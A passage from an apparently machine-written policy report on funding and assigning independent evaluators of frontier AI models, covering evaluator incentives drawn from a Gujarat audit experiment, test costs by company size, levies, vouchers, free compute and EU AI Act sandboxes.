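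Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The fund could pay the evaluator a set fee for a defined set of tests, so the developer could not withhold payment. The fee must cover the full cost, or evaluators will skimp on the work, as some did in Gujarat. Even a generous fixed fee gives an evaluator some reason to do as little as possible. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share the results of their work so others can judge its quality.

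Random assignment would address evaluators' fear of not being let back in, because developers would no longer choose their evaluators. It requires several evaluators that can do the same test, so it might work for hacking but not for biology, where the fund might have only one or two to choose from. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator that has a real conflict of interest or weak security, but the fund should decide whether the objection is fair, because unlimited objections would let developers choose their evaluators by elimination.

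Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat. The second evaluator would need the developer to provide the same version of the model, the same tools and enough time. There would also be far fewer results to check. Suppose an evaluator does ten tests a year, two of them badly, and the fund repeats two at random. The chance of repeating at least one of the bad ones is 1 − (8/10 × 7/9), or about 38%. Over three years it rises to about 76%. An evaluator could do poor work for some time before anyone noticed, although the prospect of a check might still deter deliberate cheating.

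Paying evaluators for accuracy would work only where someone knows the right answer. Technicians can check a soot reading by measuring again, but nobody knows a new model's true ability to carry out a cyberattack. The fund could reward evaluators for correctly measuring a model with known abilities, such as one a hub might use to check its spokes, but it should not reward them for agreeing with one another.

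The experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are paid and assigned affects their honesty, but weaker evidence of how much the same changes would improve frontier testing. The auditors in Gujarat knew how to take readings but often reported them falsely. Frontier evaluators face more technical uncertainty, and no published evidence shows that they falsify results on a similar scale. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish plants, so an honest report on a dangerous model will change less if no authority can act on it.

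### The cost by size of company

Much of the cost of a test, like the work of preparing for one, does not depend on the developer's size. If every developer paid $400,000, the bill would take very different shares of their revenue:

| Annual revenue | $400,000 as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.008% |
| $500 million | 0.08% |
| $15 million | 2.7% |
| $5 million | 8% |

The $500 million row represents the revenue threshold in California and Illinois, and the $15 million row represents the hypothetical Nairobi developer. The $400,000 is METR's estimate of the API credits it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That work was an incident investigation, not a routine test, and the figure excludes staff pay.

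A routine test could cost much less. At $350,000 a year each, three people working for three weeks would cost about $61,000. If the team were busy only 60% of the time, so that developers did not wait long, fees would also have to cover the idle weeks, raising the price to about $101,000. That is 0.7% of the Nairobi developer's revenue and 2% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million. The price does not include computing, new test material or the developer's own engineers.

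Revenue also overstates what a small company can afford if the company is losing money. A start-up with investors might easily pay $101,000, while one with the same revenue but no investors might struggle to.

### Scaled fees and vouchers

The US Food and Drug Administration already scales its fees for reviewing medical devices to company size. A company with annual sales of up to $100 million, counting its affiliates, can pay a quarter of the standard fee for the main types of application. A company with sales of up to $30 million can have the fee waived on its first application for the strictest kind of approval. Smaller companies still have to meet the same safety requirements.

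The EU AI Act, which is in force, has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems. Fees for conformity assessments by notified bodies must take account of the needs of small and medium-sized enterprises and be reduced in proportion to their size and market. But notified bodies don't assess frontier models as such, so the provision would not reduce the cost of a frontier evaluation. Most duties on high-risk systems have also not yet taken effect, so there is little evidence that the reductions work.

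A levy could pay for frontier testing on the same principle. If the fund paid for 30 tests a year at the high figure of $400,000 each, plus repeat checks on a fifth of them, it would need $14.4 million. A flat rate of 0.0144% would raise that sum if developers' combined revenue were $100 billion. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $72,000 a year and one with $5 million would pay $720, whether or not the fund tested their models that year. Collecting $720 might cost more than it raised, so the fund could exempt the smallest companies from the levy and still test their models.

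A government could also give small developers vouchers that they could spend only on accredited evaluations, though no government appears to offer these for frontier testing. A voucher lowers the price to the developer, but if the developer chooses where to spend it, evaluators still have to please their customers. The fund should therefore assign the evaluator, as in Gujarat. If every evaluation team is already busy, more vouchers would lengthen the queue or raise prices until teams had hired more people.

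### Free computing and software

Governments already give small developers computing power, mainly to build models. The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and other small companies free time on public supercomputers. India's government allocated the start-up Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months to train its model. A government could reserve 1% of such a grant, about 41 chips for the same six months, for third-party testing. The evaluator should control the reserved share, because a developer behind schedule would be tempted to use it for more training.

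Free computing would cover only part of the cost of a test, because people still have to write the tasks and read the transcripts. This is true even for tests of AI agents, which may run for hours and use a lot of computing.

Inspect, the UK institute's free, open testing platform, saves a small team some of that work by handling tasks, tools and scoring. METR's Hawk tool runs evaluations on top of Inspect, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. This is good evidence that experienced evaluators find Inspect useful, but it doesn't show that a 15-person developer could run a sound test with it. A developer that uses Inspect to test its own model also still lacks an independent evaluation.

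Vals AI offers a commercial equivalent, Vals Smith, which lets anyone turn a public collection of code into a coding benchmark. New users get 120 free credits. A start-up could use it to compare versions of its model before paying for outside work, but a coding score is little evidence of whether the model is dangerous. In *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, Scale AI offered to test models from developers of all sizes, which was closer to what a small frontier developer needs. Scale does not appear to have published an example of a small developer that used the offer.

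### The AI Act's sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision, usually before it goes on sale. The AI Act requires each EU member state to have at least one, alone or jointly with others. Small and medium-sized enterprises can take part for free, although the authorities may recover exceptional costs. Those with a registered office or branch in the EU get priority if they meet the entry conditions. The Nairobi developer would not get priority unless it opened an EU branch.

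A company that completes the process can ask for written proof and a report on what it did and learned. Regulators and notified bodies must take these documents into account, which could shorten a later assessment. The company remains liable for harm to others, but regulators may not fine it for breaking the Act if it followed the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

Spain started early and admitted 12 high-risk systems to its sandbox in 2025. This shows that companies will use a sandbox, but these systems were products with specific uses, such as medical devices, not frontier models. Officials running a national sandbox may know a lot about product law but have nobody who can test a model's hacking or biology capabilities. A sandbox would be most useful to a small frontier developer if the officials could send the model to a competent evaluator and pay for the testing from a central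 fund.
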